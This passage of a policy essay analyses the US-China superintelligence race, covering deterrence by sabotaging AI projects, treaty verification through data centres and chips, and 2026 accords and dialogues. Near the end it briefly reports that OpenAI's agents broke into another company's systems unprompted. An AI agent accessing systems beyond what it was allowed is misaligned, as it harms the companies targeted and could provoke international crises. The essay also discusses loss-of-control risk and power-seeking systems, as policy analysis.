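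Chinese interest in superintelligence also appears to be growing. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. American opponents of a moratorium cite this as proof that China would not stop. By October 2025, NBC News was reporting that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but it reaches no firm conclusion about what this means. A reader of *The Selfish Moratorium* pointed to China's latest five-year plan as evidence that China mainly wants cheap models in factories and public services.

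Wu's plan is good evidence of what one company wants, but weaker evidence of what the Chinese government wants. However, the American race also started with companies, and politicians adopted it later. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is also limited, because a government with a secret programme would not discuss it in public. Katzke and Futerman think such a programme would be too large to hide, but a government could conceal its intentions more easily than its data centres.

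Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, Americans would still have to worry about being overtaken, because a country can be close behind without trying to be first. Chinese companies improving their models for ordinary commercial reasons could pass American companies that stopped for two years. But a government that wants AI mainly for its factories would give up less by agreeing not to build superintelligence, so it should be easier to persuade than one that wants to dominate the world. The United States would make China harder to persuade by convincing it that the two countries were in a race.

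### Attacking before the race is over

A state that expects to lose the race could also attack its rival before the rival finishes. Katzke and Futerman argue that this creates a dilemma for an American project. If Chinese spies can steal its results, the United States gains no lasting lead. If they can't, China may see an attack as its last chance to avoid permanent subordination.

The United States could escape this trap if China did not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then China would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might try to hide how close it was to finishing, but China could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. China might also refrain from attacking because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

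China might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, betting that the United States would not risk nuclear war in response. In a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players who had fallen behind regularly went to war with the leader. War games are weak evidence of what governments would do, because the players have already accepted that the technology is decisive. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

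### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed turning this threat into a source of stability. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project. They would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres only as a last resort. Since every state would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this would cost states less, and be less likely to fail, than investing hugely in winning.

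The threat of sabotage lowers the expected payoff of racing alone. If a lone racer in the prisoner's dilemma gets 4 when it finishes and 2 when its rival stops it, a 50% chance of being stopped reduces its expected payoff to 3, no more than it would get if both sides held back. Unlike a treaty, this deterrent doesn't require either side to trust the other.

Deterrence requires both sides to believe in the threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that a government that doubts superintelligence is dangerous or decisive will not expect anyone to go to war over it, and so will not hold back. States would also need to know when a project had gone too far, and that point would shift as the technology changed. One side might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed the other was training a forbidden system there. If the chance of such a mistake were 3% a year, the chance of at least one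 in ten years would be 26%.

Better security could make the arrangement more dangerous, because missiles would be the only remaining threat if cyberattacks and sabotage stopped working. Even in wartime, states with strong cyber forces have rarely managed to severely damage a chosen target, and a well-protected AI project might be able to repair its own software flaws. Better algorithms and chips would also eventually let a state build dangerous systems without relying on a few enormous data centres, which would leave fewer large targets for missiles.

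Deterrence could still buy time for alignment research and negotiations. But states might use that time to build AI systems meant mainly to outwit and overpower a rival, which would make those systems more likely to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't tell whether the risk of nuclear escalation would be higher under MAIM or in a race. They consider deterrence most useful if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance seems close and nobody has a better way to prevent it.

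### What the two sides could check

An agreement would not need threats of this kind if each side could see that the other was keeping it. How good the checks must be depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that cheats gets 4 if its rival doesn't notice and 2 if the rival notices and starts racing too, so it gains by cheating unless the chance of detection is at least 50%. In the trust dilemma, a state would not want to cheat even if it were sure to escape detection, so inspections serve to reassure both sides. A state that takes the risk of losing control seriously therefore needs less watching.

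Arms control often fails even when both sides would benefit from it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists whom Katzke and Futerman cite, attribute this to a tradeoff between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to rule out cheating may also give the inspecting country information that would help it in a war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the tradeoff is worst for technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy.

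This describes AI in general well, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all of it would be infeasible. They think superintelligence is different. With present methods, building it would take the largest data centres and specialised chips, which satellites and records of energy use could reveal. Nobody depends on it yet, because it does not exist. If states kept these data centres separate from the ones that run their military systems, inspectors could visit them without learning much about the military.

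Some things would be fairly easy to check in this way:

- where the largest data centres are and roughly how much power they use
- where large shipments of advanced chips go
- whether a site open to inspectors has the number and type of chips its owner has declared.

Finding out what the chips were computing would be much harder. The data centres that could train a superintelligence can also train the next commercial model or serve millions of customers, so the distinction Katzke and Futerman rely on is less clear than they suggest. Inspectors would need access to the companies' records, or chips that could report on their own use. Katzke and Futerman also propose outside auditors and protection for whistleblowers, so that a cheat would have to get past several independent checks.

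Satellites cannot detect better algorithms. If researchers found a way to train a dangerous system on far fewer chips, or to divide the training among many small sites, a limit on large data centres would not cover it, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge. Counting data centres will reveal less as algorithms improve, so a treaty would have to tighten its limits over time.

Inspectors also can't verify intentions, or confirm that nobody has built a system that has no agreed definition. Experts could not agree in September 2026 whether AGI had arrived, so a treaty that just banned AGI would cause repeated disputes. A workable treaty would have to limit something measurable, such as the computing power used to train a model, though this is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

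Detecting a violation matters less if no enforcement follows. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions but find few concrete proposals strong enough for a technology that might decide who rules the world. Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think governments that understood the danger would rarely need such enforcement. They may be right about two well-informed superpowers, but a treaty would also have to deal with a smaller state that thought the risk was exaggerated.

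Rivals can cooperate in some ways without inspecting each other. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want an accidental Soviet launch. Rendall and colleagues argue that states have the same reason to share alignment methods with rivals.

### The calls and agreements of 2026

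In September 2026 several leaders of American AI companies said publicly that development was moving too fast. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

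Embedded evaluators could see some things that satellites can't, such as what a company is training and whether it is following its own safety rules. But the two companies promised only to let outsiders watch them, and neither promised to slow down. Watching helps in a trust dilemma if each company learns that the others are holding back. If each learns that the others are going as fast as they can, it has a reason to do the same.

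Three days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In August he had called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. Companies that agree to slow down need a way to include any that don't, and within a single country the government could provide that.

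On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord. AP reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures might make the companies more careful, but the accord is not legally enforceable, and an auditor who found a problem could not order a company to stop. Trump vowed on the same day never to "stifle" AI. The accord also did not bind any Chinese developer, so the objection that American restraint would let China win still applied.

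The United States and China had taken a small step of their own a few days earlier. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the American government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The different names may reflect only diplomatic caution, but both governments would have to acknowledge that superintelligence was the subject in order to agree to restrain it.

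The incident channel could be useful even if the dialogue led nowhere. In July OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without anyone ordering it. If American agents did the same to a Chinese power company during a crisis, Chinese officials might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation if they believed it. But neither a channel nor a dialogue limits what anyone may build. To change the incentives to race, the two governments would have to agree on a limit they could measure, let each other check it, and decide in advance what would happen if one broke it.
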